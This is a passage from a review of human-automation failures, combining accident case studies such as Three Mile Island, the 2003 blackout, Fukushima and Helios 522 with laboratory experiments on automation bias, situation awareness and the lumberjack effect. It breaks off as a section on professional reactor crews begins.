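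The crew at Three Mile Island cut back emergency injection that the automation had correctly started, but the Beznau operator stopped the leak before any injection had begun. The automatic logic at Beznau required low pressure and a low pressurizer level at the same time, and the level was high. The same misleading measurement later misled the Three Mile Island crew. Injection at Beznau began 11 minutes after the reactor shut down, once the leak had stopped and the level had dropped. The NRC directed American plants with this logic to change it.

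### The North American blackout, 2003

FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, ran its part of the grid with a computer system that collected readings and raised an alarm when one was outside its limits. Shortly after 2 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm program stalled, and nothing alerted the operators. The cause was a bug in the software, which engineers had compiled from four million lines of code, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004).

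FirstEnergy's operators saw no new alarms on their screens, just as on a quiet afternoon, and took the grid to be healthy. CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* quotes the investigators' finding that they "remained unaware that their electrical system condition was beginning to degrade". Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and switched off. Neighbouring grid operators telephoned about signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's staff saw nothing on their own screens to match the calls. The company's computer staff knew that servers had failed and restarted them, but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

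The operators mostly did nothing because they saw no reason to act. They could have cut power to some customers around Cleveland to relieve the remaining lines. Soon after 4 p.m. the failures spread beyond anyone's control, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) concluded that the blackout had been preventable.

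A better interface would have shown whether the alarm program was running. The control room could have had a clock showing when the program last processed a reading, or a test alarm every few minutes with a loud warning if one failed to arrive. Either check would have to run on separate equipment, since a stalled program cannot report that it has stalled. Such checks cost little, but designers must first anticipate that the alarm system could fail silently while the rest of the computer keeps working.

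### Fukushima Daiichi unit 1, 2011

When an earthquake struck north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011, unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down and its isolation condenser started. The condenser takes steam from the reactor and condenses it in pipes that run through a tank of water. The condensed water then flows back to the reactor by gravity. The system needs no pumps, but certain valves must be open. The crew were switching it on and off by hand to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly when the tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment.

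The condenser's valves were also meant to seal the pipes if one broke, so the designers had made them close if their control circuits lost power. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimated that the loss of power left the isolation valves almost completely closed and that the condenser provided no cooling from then on.

The control room at Fukushima Dai-ichi lost its lights and most of its instruments, so the operators could not see the valve positions. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, by the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, reports that the plant's rules made the shift supervisor responsible for decisions in an accident. The supervisor did not know whether the reactor had any cooling, but the site's emergency office, in another building, assumed the condenser was running.

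Some battery power returned for a while, and indicator lamps showed that two of the valves were closed. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the crew opened them at 6:18 p.m. and the condenser generated steam. Seven minutes later the crew closed one again, apparently because the steam had stopped and they feared the tank had run dry. It still held water, and inspectors found it 65% full in October, compared with a normal 80%. Leaving the valve open might not have saved the core, because the inner valves, which the crew could not check, were probably almost shut.

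Nobody on the shift had used the condenser in a real event before. To help them, an interface would have had to show the valve positions and the tank level without power from the plant, and show the emergency office when anyone had last confirmed that the condenser was working. But the crew and the office might have managed without a display if they had known that these valves close when the power fails. They could then have inferred from the dark control room that the cooling had probably stopped.

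### Helios Airways flight 522, 2005

Helios flight 522, a Boeing 737, left Cyprus for Athens on 14 August 2005 with 121 people aboard. Greece's air accident board, the AAIASB, published the official account, *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522*, in 2006. A 737 normally controls its cabin pressure automatically by moving a valve that lets air out. Before the flight, engineers had pressurised the cabin on the ground to check a noisy door for leaks. According to FlightGlobal's *Similarity of alarm sounds highlighted*, this check requires setting the pressure system to manual on the same panel that the pilots use.

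The pressure selector was set to manual at takeoff, so the automatic system did not regulate cabin pressure, and the air thinned as the aircraft climbed. The autopilot did not respond to the falling pressure and continued the climb.

A green light on the overhead panel showed manual mode, but pilots also expect green when all is well. At around 12,000 feet a horn sounded, the same one used on the ground to warn that an aircraft is not properly set up for take-off. Other lights later showed that the passengers' oxygen masks had dropped and that some system needed attention.

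The pilots apparently took the horn for the take-off warning, although that warning made no sense in the air. They radioed the airline's engineers about the horn and a cooling fault in the electronics. They did not put on their masks or stop the climb, and they soon passed out from lack of oxygen. The autopilot flew on to Athens and circled until the fuel ran out, and everyone aboard died. The board's direct causes, as listed in Cyprus Mail's *Summary of the Greek Air Accident Investigating Committee report*, include the crew's failure to notice the selector during the preflight procedure and two later checklists, their failure to identify the warnings, and their incapacitation.

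A better interface would have needed a sound or labelled light with only one meaning, and would have needed to make manual mode look like something to correct. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, writes that the accident called into question the assumptions that had allowed one horn to give two warnings, and led to changes in the 737 cockpit. It also mentions poor checklist discipline, and the existing panel did give the pilots three chances to catch the mistake.

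A life support fault also impairs the person who has to diagnose it, which reactor and grid faults mostly don't. A power plant operator puzzled by an alarm can keep thinking, but a pilot or astronaut short of oxygen thinks less clearly each minute and may not notice. Better warnings would help only in the first few minutes. After that, something other than the crew has to act, perhaps an autopilot that descends when nobody answers the warning.

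### Forsmark and the Iberian blackout

On 25 July 2006, a short circuit in a switchyard outside the Forsmark plant in Sweden caused a voltage surge in the electrical systems of reactor 1. The reactor shut down automatically, but two of its four battery-backed supplies failed, and two of its four emergency diesel generators delivered no power. Accounts differ on whether those generators failed to start or started but failed to connect.

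Many control room readings were missing or wrong. The staff had difficulty supervising the plant, according to incident-scale text reproduced by the Laka Foundation. They still restored the missing power by hand after about 22 minutes, and the Swedish regulator preliminarily found that they had handled the event correctly, Modern Power Systems reported.

The conditions for restarting the Forsmark reactor, published by Nord Pool (2006), included a requirement that the control room's displays survive a loss of electricity. Forsmark is a good example of people making up for automation that did not work. However, the two working cooling trains could keep the core covered on their own, so people were not needed to prevent a meltdown.

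The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was mostly about how fast people and machines could control voltage. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel, which attributed the blackout to many interacting factors. Grid voltage rises when there is too much reactive power, the part of the flow that sloshes back and forth without doing useful work, so something has to absorb the excess. ENTSO-E's briefing covers several ways of doing so, and the emergency schemes behind them:

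| Means of control | Manual or automatic | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power | Manual | Operators needed time to decide and switch them |
| Conventional generators | Automatic | Their support for the voltage was not effective |
| Renewable generators | No reaction to voltage | Their reactive power did not adjust as the voltage rose |
| Overvoltage disconnection of generators | Automatic | It took away generators that had been absorbing reactive power, in a cascade |
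| System defence plans, including load shedding | Automatic | They activated but could not stop the collapse |

A clearer display might have helped the operators use the shunt reactors a little sooner, but no display could have given them enough time once generators started to disconnect. Bainbridge's rule that failures developing within seconds need a reliable automatic response fits this case better than any advice about displays. The implied remedy is to let more equipment respond to voltage automatically and to show operators how much of that response is left.

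### Five kinds of failure

These events involve five ways in which the interaction between operators and automation can fail.

| Kind of failure | Clearest examples |
|---|---|
| **Hidden plant state:** the operator cannot see what the process is doing | Coolant boiling at Three Mile Island while the pressurizer looked full; lines lost in Ohio |
| **Hidden automation state:** the operator cannot see what the machine has done or stopped doing | The relief valve light; the stalled alarm program; the condenser valves at Fukushima; manual mode on the Helios flight |
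| **Ambiguous alarm:** the operator gets a warning but cannot tell what it means | The Helios horn; more than 100 alarms at Three Mile Island |
| **Wrong override:** the operator stops a machine that was doing the right thing | Cutting back injection at Three Mile Island |
| **No practice:** the operator has never handled this situation | Boiling in the core at Three Mile Island; the condenser at Fukushima |

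The boundaries between these categories are loose. The relief valve could count as a case of hidden plant state, since the crew did not know the valve's position. But the light correctly showed that the automation had removed the opening power, and the crew mistook this command to close for confirmation that the valve had closed. Forsmark is mainly a case of hidden plant state, because the readings disappeared. The Iberian blackout does not fit any category well, which is a reason not to treat every failure of a partly manual system as an interface problem.

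In all four cases described at length, the state of the automation was hidden from the operators, but only Three Mile Island involved a clear wrong override. That override was a sensible response to a false picture of the plant, given what the crew had learned about letting the pressurizer fill with water. Taking the pump controls away from operators would have prevented the damage that day but left the false picture in place. The Forsmark crew, however, needed manual control to restore power. Since Three Mile Island, standards committees have written rules on when operators may interrupt a protective action.

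The classification also helps show who can fix each kind of problem. Better displays can reveal hidden states and, with some work on the alarms, clarify ambiguous warnings, but they do much less for someone who has never practised. The Commission found that operators at Three Mile Island knew roughly what boiling in the core was but had never been specifically trained in its dangers. A meter showing the margin to boiling would have helped them only if they had known why that margin mattered.

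### From accidents to design

It is tempting to read these cases as proof that better interfaces would have prevented the accidents. There are several reasons to be careful.

Hindsight can affect investigators' judgment of what operators should have noticed. The Commission on the Three Mile Island accident wrote that falling pressure and a constant coolant temperature should have clearly alerted the operators to a leak. Its staff had six months, knew the outcome, and had data from a special recorder that the reactor's supplier had fitted for start-up and never removed. During the accident, the crew's alarm printer was running more than an hour late, and a hot drain pipe was not a clear sign of a leak because the pipe was always rather hot.

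One way to allow for hindsight is to check whether other people made the same mistake without knowing the outcome. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant did so in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose, and they wrongly interfered with the injection. George Kunder, a technical superintendent who reached Three Mile Island at about 4:45 a.m., was also puzzled, because he had never seen a high level together with low pressure. Misleading conditions in the plant are therefore a much better explanation than unusual carelessness by the four men.

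Accident reports are also a skewed sample, because investigators write long reports about disasters and short ones, or none, about recoveries. Beznau's crew dealt with their stuck valve in minutes, and the NRC sent the reports to American plants only in September 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident that the reports might have helped to prevent. The Swiss Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Final Report No. 1980* describes a near miss in December 2006 that resembled the Helios accident. An airliner's crew forgot to switch on the air conditioning and pressurisation and did not notice during the climb, and a defective switch kept the cabin altitude warning from sounding. The flight ended as a serious incident, and whatever prevented a crash is at least as interesting to a designer as the crew's mistake.

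Accident reports also leave out the uneventful hours. Pigford counted 480 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States up to 1979. With one such accident in that time, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 86 reactor-years to one in 19,000, which is too wide to distinguish a good control room from a bad one.

Counting stuck valves does little to show how often they lead to serious core damage. The Beznau and Three Mile Island documents mention four cases, including an earlier one at Three Mile Island, and one of the four led to serious core damage. But people found those cases by looking for precedents, so one in four is not a reliable estimate of the risk. Nobody seems to have counted the times when a valve stuck, an operator closed the backup valve, and the shift went on as usual.

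These accidents all had several causes. At Three Mile Island, the Commission thought the event would have stayed minor if the valve had closed, if the crew had realised that it was open, or if they had left the injection running. A better valve, a better display or better training could each have kept it minor, so the accident doesn't show which is most worth funding.

What counts as a cause also depends on who is asking. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the North American grid reliability organisation NERC, deliberately does not list "the alarm processor failed" as a cause, because NERC looks for decisions by people and organisations that can be held responsible. The final US-Canadian report, as The Register summarises it, put most of the blame on FirstEnergy for poor communications, inadequate training and untrimmed trees. This is a reasonable way to decide who has to change, but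 a designer also needs to know that the alarms could stop without anyone noticing, and could easily miss that in a list of causes compiled NERC's way.

### Mechanisms that nobody would stage

Accident evidence is most useful because it reveals mechanisms that no experimenter would have thought to include in a study, or could have included. It is hard to imagine a researcher before 1979 proposing a study in which a light installed after one valve stuck hides the next stuck valve, while a long-standing leak seems to explain the hot pipe, and just as hard to imagine a study in which the alarms fail without notice and outside callers know more about the grid than its operators do. No ethics committee would let a researcher deprive pilots of oxygen at 30,000 feet to test how they interpret a warning horn.

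I find this convincing as evidence of mechanisms. A single well-documented case is enough to show that something *can* happen, even though the sample is skewed and nobody counted the hours without accidents. The four limits apply to claims that such an event is common or that a particular display would have prevented it. Those claims need other evidence, some of which is fairly easy to get. For example, researchers can give one group of crews a light that shows the command sent to a valve and another group a light that shows the valve's position, then time how long each group takes to find the leak.

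Engineers can also learn how an accident could happen from an incident that does no serious harm. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, did so from the Davis-Besse incident. In a memo written 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident, he urged the company to give operators clear instructions about leaving the emergency cooling on. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns. The Commission found that none of these warnings had reached the plants. An operator at Three Mile Island had also complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but his company took no corrective action.

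## Laboratory experiments with simulated life support and process plants

In a laboratory, an experimenter can present dozens of people with the same fault, change only the aid they receive, and count how many cope. Much of this work has used a simulated spacecraft cabin, and some has used a simplified reactor.

### Measuring awareness, workload and complacency

A standard test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks the participant about the plant, then scores the answers against the simulator's records. Here is an invented example from a cabin with a blocked nitrogen valve.

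| Question | Level of awareness | Simulator record | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the oxygen concentration? | Perceiving | 20.1% | 20.0% | 1 |
| Is carbon dioxide rising or falling? | Perceiving | Rising | Rising | 1 |
| How does the nitrogen flow compare with normal? | Perceiving | Far below | Normal | 0 |
| What is the aid doing? | Understanding | Waiting for approval | Waiting for approval | 1 |
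| Which fault is present? | Understanding | Blocked valve | Bad pressure sensor | 0 |
| Where will the pressure be in two minutes? | Foreseeing | Below its limit | Within limits | 0 |

The participant scores three out of six, or 50%. The pattern of errors is more informative than the total, since one misread flow could explain all three wrong answers. A real study would average scores over several freezes and many participants.

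SAGAT freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and tests what participants remember. An operator who remembers few numbers but knows exactly where to find them would score badly and might still run the plant well. The freezes also interrupt the work, and participants soon learn what kinds of questions to expect.

It is much easier to ask people how aware they felt. In the short version of the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants rate three things on seven-point scales, and the researchers combine them:

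SA = U − (D − S)

SART calculates situation awareness as U − (D − S), where U is an operator's rating of how well they understood the situation, D is how much attention it demanded, and S is how much attention they had to give. An operator working hard on a correctly diagnosed fault might report 6, 6 and 5, for a score of 5. An operator who hasn't noticed the fault can't report missing it, and might report 6, 2 and 5, for a score of 9. Higher demand lowers the score, so SART partly measures workload.

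The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and researchers often just average the six ratings. A score for a whole session can hide two frantic minutes in a quiet half-hour. A low score may mean either that the aid is helping or that the person has stopped paying attention. Researchers therefore often add a small second task to measure how much attention participants have left for it.

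Measuring complacency requires a record of what people do. If each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, the computer can log which ones they open before they accept the aid's diagnosis. Someone who opens three of the four readings needed to confirm a diagnosis scores 75%. The researchers have to work out beforehand which readings are necessary, which is manageable with nine possible faults but much harder in a real plant. A score below 100% does not prove complacency, because skipping a check can be reasonable when the aid is very reliable. Another limitation, which proved very important, is that a click shows only that the reading was on the screen.

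### The simulated cabin

*A conceptual framework for designing micro-worlds for complex work domains* (2000) uses the Cabin Air Management System (CAMS) as its case study. Hockey and colleagues originally developed CAMS to study how stress affects people doing complex work. Automatic subsystems keep the air in a simulated spacecraft cabin within limits, and the participant steps in when a subsystem fails. A later version, AutoCAMS, adds an automated aid that diagnoses faults.

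Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe the task in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Any of nine faults, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor, can occur in the oxygen or nitrogen supply. When one does, a master alarm lights up and a clock starts. The participant has to identify the fault and choose the right repair from a menu, then control the affected gas by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. If they chose the wrong repair, the light stays red and they continue controlling the gas by hand.

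Meanwhile, they have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a communications icon whenever it appears, about twice a minute. The aid identifies the fault as soon as the alarm comes on. In some versions it also lists the steps to take, and in others it carries them out.

### How much should the aid do?

*Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) compared three levels of help with managing faults. At the low level, participants had a computerised fault-finding guide. At the medium level, the aid diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery. At the high level, it also carried out the recovery unless the participant vetoed it. The aid failed completely in 10% of the trials.

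While the aid worked, participants diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and reported less workload. When it failed, their diagnosis slowed more at the medium level than at the high one, which surprised the researchers. The click records suggested that this was because people who did not have to carry out the recovery used the free time to study the fault. This suggests that taking work away from operators can leave them better informed if the display makes it easy to inspect the system.

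Manzey and colleagues later pointed out a problem with this comparison. The high-level aid always waited a fixed time for a veto, so participants could not speed it up by approving quickly. The groups were therefore under different time pressure, and all participants were also improving with practice.

In their own first experiment, Manzey and colleagues let participants approve the aid's plan as soon as they liked. They recruited 56 engineering students who had never used the simulation, trained them for a day, and split them into four groups of 14. One group worked by hand in all five 40-minute blocks. The others had an aid in the middle three blocks and worked by hand in the first and last. Each block had six faults. The aid diagnosed these correctly in the blocks where it was available, but it misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of the fourth block.

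| Measure | Aid diagnoses | Aid also advises | Aid also acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to identify a fault | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time oxygen was out of range during faults | 143 s | 138 s | 103 s |
| Accepted the false diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Manual control of oxygen afterwards, compared with before | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

Participants with any of the aids got almost every routine diagnosis right, while the manual group got 91% right. As one would expect, the aid that also acted kept the oxygen in range for longer. It also shortened the time to identify a fault, even though all three aids gave the same diagnosis at the same moment, because participants using it approved the diagnosis sooner. For the most complex faults, these participants tended to skip the test actions that would have distinguished one fault from another.

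When the aid was removed in the last block, all the groups could still diagnose faults as well as before. Only the group whose aid had controlled the gas for them showed any sign of lost skill, and only in controlling it by hand. This was mostly because the other groups had kept improving with practice that this group missed, rather than because its own skill had declined.

The false diagnosis was more serious. Eighteen of the 42 people with an aid accepted it, so 57% of that group identified the fault correctly, compared with 93% (13 of 14) of the people without an aid. A cost calculation would miss this drop if it took a human backup's error rate from people working alone.

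Still, the aided groups did better overall. If an aid raises accuracy from 91% to 100% when it is right and lowers it to 57% when it is wrong, people would do better without it only if it misdiagnosed more than about one fault in five. This rough calculation treats all wrong diagnoses as equally serious, which they would not be if the aid's rare mistakes involved a cabin's oxygen supply.

How often people accepted the false diagnosis did not differ significantly between the three aids, but this is weak evidence that the true rates are similar. With 14 people in a group, five errors are compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 65%.

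### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 people who accepted the false diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to check it, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid. The timing records may help explain why they missed the mistake. Participants who caught it spent longer than usual on each reading once the readings stopped making sense, while those who missed it moved on at their normal pace.

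Manzey and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment with 88 new students, all using the aid that diagnosed, advised and acted. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected a false diagnosis, the simulation stopped, and the researchers asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the participant had checked and how those readings related to each other. This resembles a SAGAT freeze, except that the participant's decision triggers the pause.

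Eleven people accepted the aid's false diagnosis, and six of them had not checked all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 people who caught the mistake, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings.

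The numbers are small, but they matter for design. Requiring operators to open each relevant reading before they can approve a plan would not have helped the 11 people in the first experiment who had already opened them all. Asking operators to enter the value, or to say whether it is high or low before seeing the diagnosis, might work better, though Manzey and colleagues did not test this.

The result also shows that an information-sampling score can be misleading. Participants in the first experiment opened about 93.5% of the necessary readings on average, which looks like diligent checking, but 43% of those with an aid accepted the false diagnosis.

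### Training people with failures

The researchers had told all the participants that the aid was good but imperfect and that they should check it. Half of those in the second experiment also saw the aid get its first diagnosis of the session wrong. At the end of the session, 2 of these 44 people accepted a false diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had only received the warning.

The early failure sharply reduced people's trust in the aid, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses for trust to recover. Even as trust recovered, they kept checking more thoroughly than the other group, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92.0%. A designer who measured only trust would therefore have wrongly concluded that the effect of the failure had worn off.

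A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make people more likely to accept a false one. Among those who had not seen a failure, 6 of 22 accepted the false diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did after twenty. The difference is too small to interpret, but it does not support the idea that complacency grows steadily with each success, at least over a couple of hours.

The same Berlin laboratory had already tested failures as a training method in a 2008 experiment with 24 participants. Trainees who encountered false diagnoses during practice later checked the aid more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told that it could fail. About a fifth of the participants still accepted a false diagnosis in the test.

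In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether seeing one kind of failure would make people wary of other kinds. They trained half of another 24 people with an aid that missed two of ten faults, so that no alarm came on, and the other half with an aid that caught every fault. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed two faults and then misdiagnosed one. The researchers analysed data from 23 participants, excluding one who ignored the instructions.

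| Mistake in the test | Had only heard of failures | Had seen missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Training with missed faults made people watch the plant more closely when nothing seemed wrong. They opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the other group. The training did not improve how they checked diagnoses. In the earlier work, false diagnoses in training had improved how people checked diagnoses but not how closely they watched the plant during quiet periods. People apparently learn which part of the aid is unreliable and go on trusting the rest, so a training course has to include a failure of every function that operators may need to check.

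The table also shows that people learn quickly on the job. After overlooking one fault, the group without the special training did nearly as well as the other. But overlooking a fault in a real cabin could endanger the crew, so it would be better for them to learn beforehand.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, is more pessimistic about training. It concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to act on an aid's advice or lack of warning without checking properly, which affects experts as well as novices. It also links complacency to times when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". The drop from 9 errors to 2 is large, but two people still accepted a false diagnosis at most a couple of hours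 after seeing one.

The share of people who accepted a false diagnosis varied widely between these experiments. It was about 21% in the 2008 experiment with false diagnoses, 74% in the one with missed faults, 43% among the aided groups in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, and 20% among those in the second who had not seen a failure. The experiments used versions of the same simulation, and engineering students took part in at least three of them. Whatever caused the differences, none of these figures can be treated as the general rate at which operators accept a machine's false diagnosis.

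### The lumberjack effect

Two of the Berlin researchers took part in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which had compared at least two degrees of automation. The team wanted to test what they called the lumberjack effect, after a saying about trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall." The effect is that more automation improves routine performance but makes performance drop further when the automation fails.

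The team first ranked the systems within each experiment by how automated they were. A system ranked higher if it did more within a stage, helped at a later stage, or both. Working by hand ranked zero. For example, an aid that recommends a repair ranks above one that only diagnoses the fault. The rule cannot rank a system that does a lot at an early stage against one that does a little at a later stage, but none of the 18 experiments made such a comparison.

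They then ranked the results in each experiment, giving two systems different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by comparing every pair of systems. It is +1 if the more automated system always has the higher result, −1 if it always has the lower one, and around 0 if there is no consistent order.

For example, the three aids that Manzey and colleagues tested can be compared in three pairs. After the aids were withdrawn, people who had used the one that acted for them controlled the oxygen worse than people who had used either of the others, and those two groups tied. The more automated aid therefore did worse in two pairs and better in none, which gives a tau of −0.82 after correcting for the tie.

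| Result | Experiments | Average tau | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after return to manual | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but only the benefit in routine work is well established. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which test for an effect in one direction only. Two-tailed tests would give about 0.06 for performance after return to manual and 0.10 for situation awareness. The p-value for workload also seems to be a mistake, because the published t-value of −1.284, from 12 experiments, corresponds to a one-tailed p of about 0.11.

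Several experiments do not fit the pattern. More automation was associated with worse routine performance in an experiment on routing uncrewed aircraft, and with higher workload and better awareness in one on a dynamic control task. An air traffic control experiment showed no relation on any measure. Lorenz's group contributed two entries on performance after failure, −0.33 and +0.33, which cancel out.

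The team also reported an apparent boundary between analysing information and choosing actions. In the six experiments with systems on both sides of this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after return to manual. They suggested that choosing actions keeps operators aware of the plant, so an aid that chooses for them does more harm than one that only explains the situation. Designers who worry about failures should therefore leave the operator some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

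This is good advice for other reasons, but the evidence for the boundary is weaker than the −0.90 figure suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after people returned to manual control, and both came from the Berlin group. In one of them, Manzey and colleagues compared three aids and found that performance dropped when the aid had carried out the actions, but not when the aid had chosen them and people had carried them out themselves. That puts the drop one stage later than the proposed boundary.

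The team combined ranks because few of the original papers had reported effect sizes, but ranks discard the size of every difference. An aid that slows operators by two seconds after a failure counts the same as one that slows them by two minutes, if both differences are significant. A tau of −0.337 therefore does not mean that performance is a third worse.

An experiment with two systems can produce only a value of −1, 0 or +1. The team recognised that small experiments often miss real differences and produce ties, which pulls the average towards zero. The overall figure is an unweighted average, so the smallest experiment counts as much as the largest.

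The awareness result is also partly circular, a flaw that critics of the concept complain about. The team combined direct tests such as SAGAT with errors such as accepting a wrong diagnosis, which they took as signs of lost awareness. To the extent that the result relies on those errors, the link between awareness and failure is true by definition.

The meta-analysis counts against one popular recommendation, that a medium degree of automation gives the benefits without the drawbacks. The team found no such degree in the data, since each increase in automation seemed to bring some extra risk. Letting operators choose the degree of automation may not avoid the trade-off. In one experiment on such adaptable automation, routine performance came close to that of the fully automatic system, but operators' awareness and fault handling did not improve.

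### A reactor in miniature

Rancor, a reactor microworld from Idaho National Laboratory and the University of Idaho, reduces a nuclear plant to a core, control rods, pumps, valves, steam generators and a turbine. One display shows the piping, another gives an overview with alarms, and a third holds the controls. The simulator logs every action, and novices can learn to run it quickly.

Hall, Boring and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures*, used Rancor to compare three on-screen versions of the step-by-step instructions that reactor operators follow. The text-only version reproduces the paper procedure. The live-data version also shows plant readings and checks the logic of each step, but the operator uses separate controls. The version with built-in controls lets the operator act from within the instructions and can run some sequences automatically.

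The 27 participants, nearly all from the laboratory's intern programme, each used one type. They watched a training video, practised each scenario for three minutes, and then started up the reactor three times and dealt with a loss of feedwater three times.

| Measure | Text only | Live data | Built-in controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Revenue generated during startup | $35,072 | $124,141 | $85,608 |
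| Actions taken during loss of feedwater | 54 | 39 | 34 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 10-point scale) | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Situation awareness (SART) | 5.6 | 6.1 | 5.2 |

Workload was highest with the text-only procedure. Participants with live data earned significantly more than those with text only and tripped the plant least often. During startup, they also rated their awareness higher than those with built-in controls did. Hall and colleagues suggested that live data without built-in controls might be the "sweet spot".

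This resembles the proposed boundary between analysing and acting. The awareness result is also a little stronger than it looks. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) subtracts demand, so the lower workload with built-in controls should have raised the score, but it was still the lowest of the three.

Hall and colleagues analysed the startup results as 81 separate trials, although they came from 27 people who did three each. Someone who misunderstood the procedure probably did so every time, so the trials are not independent and the p-values are too small. They also made more than a dozen comparisons, and most of the significant results had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. The most convincing result is the difference in overall workload between text only and built-in controls, which had a p-value below 0.001. Hall and colleagues call their findings preliminary, which seems right.

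The experiment also did not test for the lumberjack effect. The plant lost its feedwater, but the procedure system never failed. To find out whether the most convenient version is also the most dangerous, someone would have to repeat the experiment with a procedure system that shows a wrong reading or runs a wrong step.

### Novices, short sessions and staged failures

Students served as participants in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. Novices bring no habits from another plant, and researchers can randomly assign them to groups, so a difference in performance between groups with different aids is probably due to the aids.

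Experiments with novices cannot show what years of experience would add, such as a sense of which readings tend to be wrong. Expertise made no visible difference in the meta-analysis, but only three of the experiments used experts, too few to tell whether it matters. Researchers also dispute whether the lumberjack effect holds for professionals.

Short sessions mainly weaken claims about skill. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, participants learned the task one day and had an aid for two hours the next. They were still improving, so the experiment could show an aid slowing their learning but could hardly show it eroding a skill they had mastered. Manzey and colleagues thought their weak results on returning to manual control might understate the effect over months and years.

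Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) looked at a longer gap. They trained 25 people extensively on a control task and retested 17 of them eight months later, without any practice in between. They did not find the general decline they had expected, although people dealing with complex faults concentrated more on the main task at the expense of others. This is mildly reassuring about thoroughly learned skills. However, the eight people who did not return may have been the ones who remembered least, and eight months away from a task is different from eight months of watching a machine do it.

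Experimenters can expose every participant to the same failure, which accident investigators cannot do. But staged failures are far too frequent to be realistic. Lorenz and colleagues' aid failed in one trial out of ten, and Manzey and colleagues' aid gave its false diagnosis after 18 correct ones, whereas a real controller might go a year without a mistake. Participants in an experiment also suspect that something will go wrong, and they are in no danger if they miss it. Each person can experience a first failure only once, so an experiment with 56 people yields only 56 yes-or-no answers to its most important question, however much other data it collects.

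The aid in AutoCAMS fails by naming the wrong fault from a short list or by giving no diagnosis. A language model in its place could attach a fluent explanation to a wrong diagnosis. The explanation might make looking without seeing more common, if operators read what a value means before they have thought about it, or less common, if it directs them to the one reading that matters. The Berlin method could test this with few changes. Researchers could give the model's explanation to half the participants, make it wrong once, then stop the simulation and ask what the nitrogen flow was.

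## Simulator experiments with professional reactor operators

Licensed reactor crews may avoid some of the mistakes that students make with automated aids. To test this, researchers have to bring working crews into a full-scope simulator. Much of this work took place at the OECD Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which was running experiments on operators and automation by 1997.

### Three days in a simulator

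Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, compared three sets of displays. They recruited six crews, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator, from a working boiling water reactor, a type in which the reactor itself makes the steam for the turbine. Halden's simulator reproduced the same plant. The crews trained for six hours on the first day. On the second day they had an hour's refresher and ran three scenarios, and on the third they ran three more before a debriefing. In each scenario, trouble could build up for five to ten minutes before any alarm, and the crew then had 30 to 40 minutes of dealing with it.

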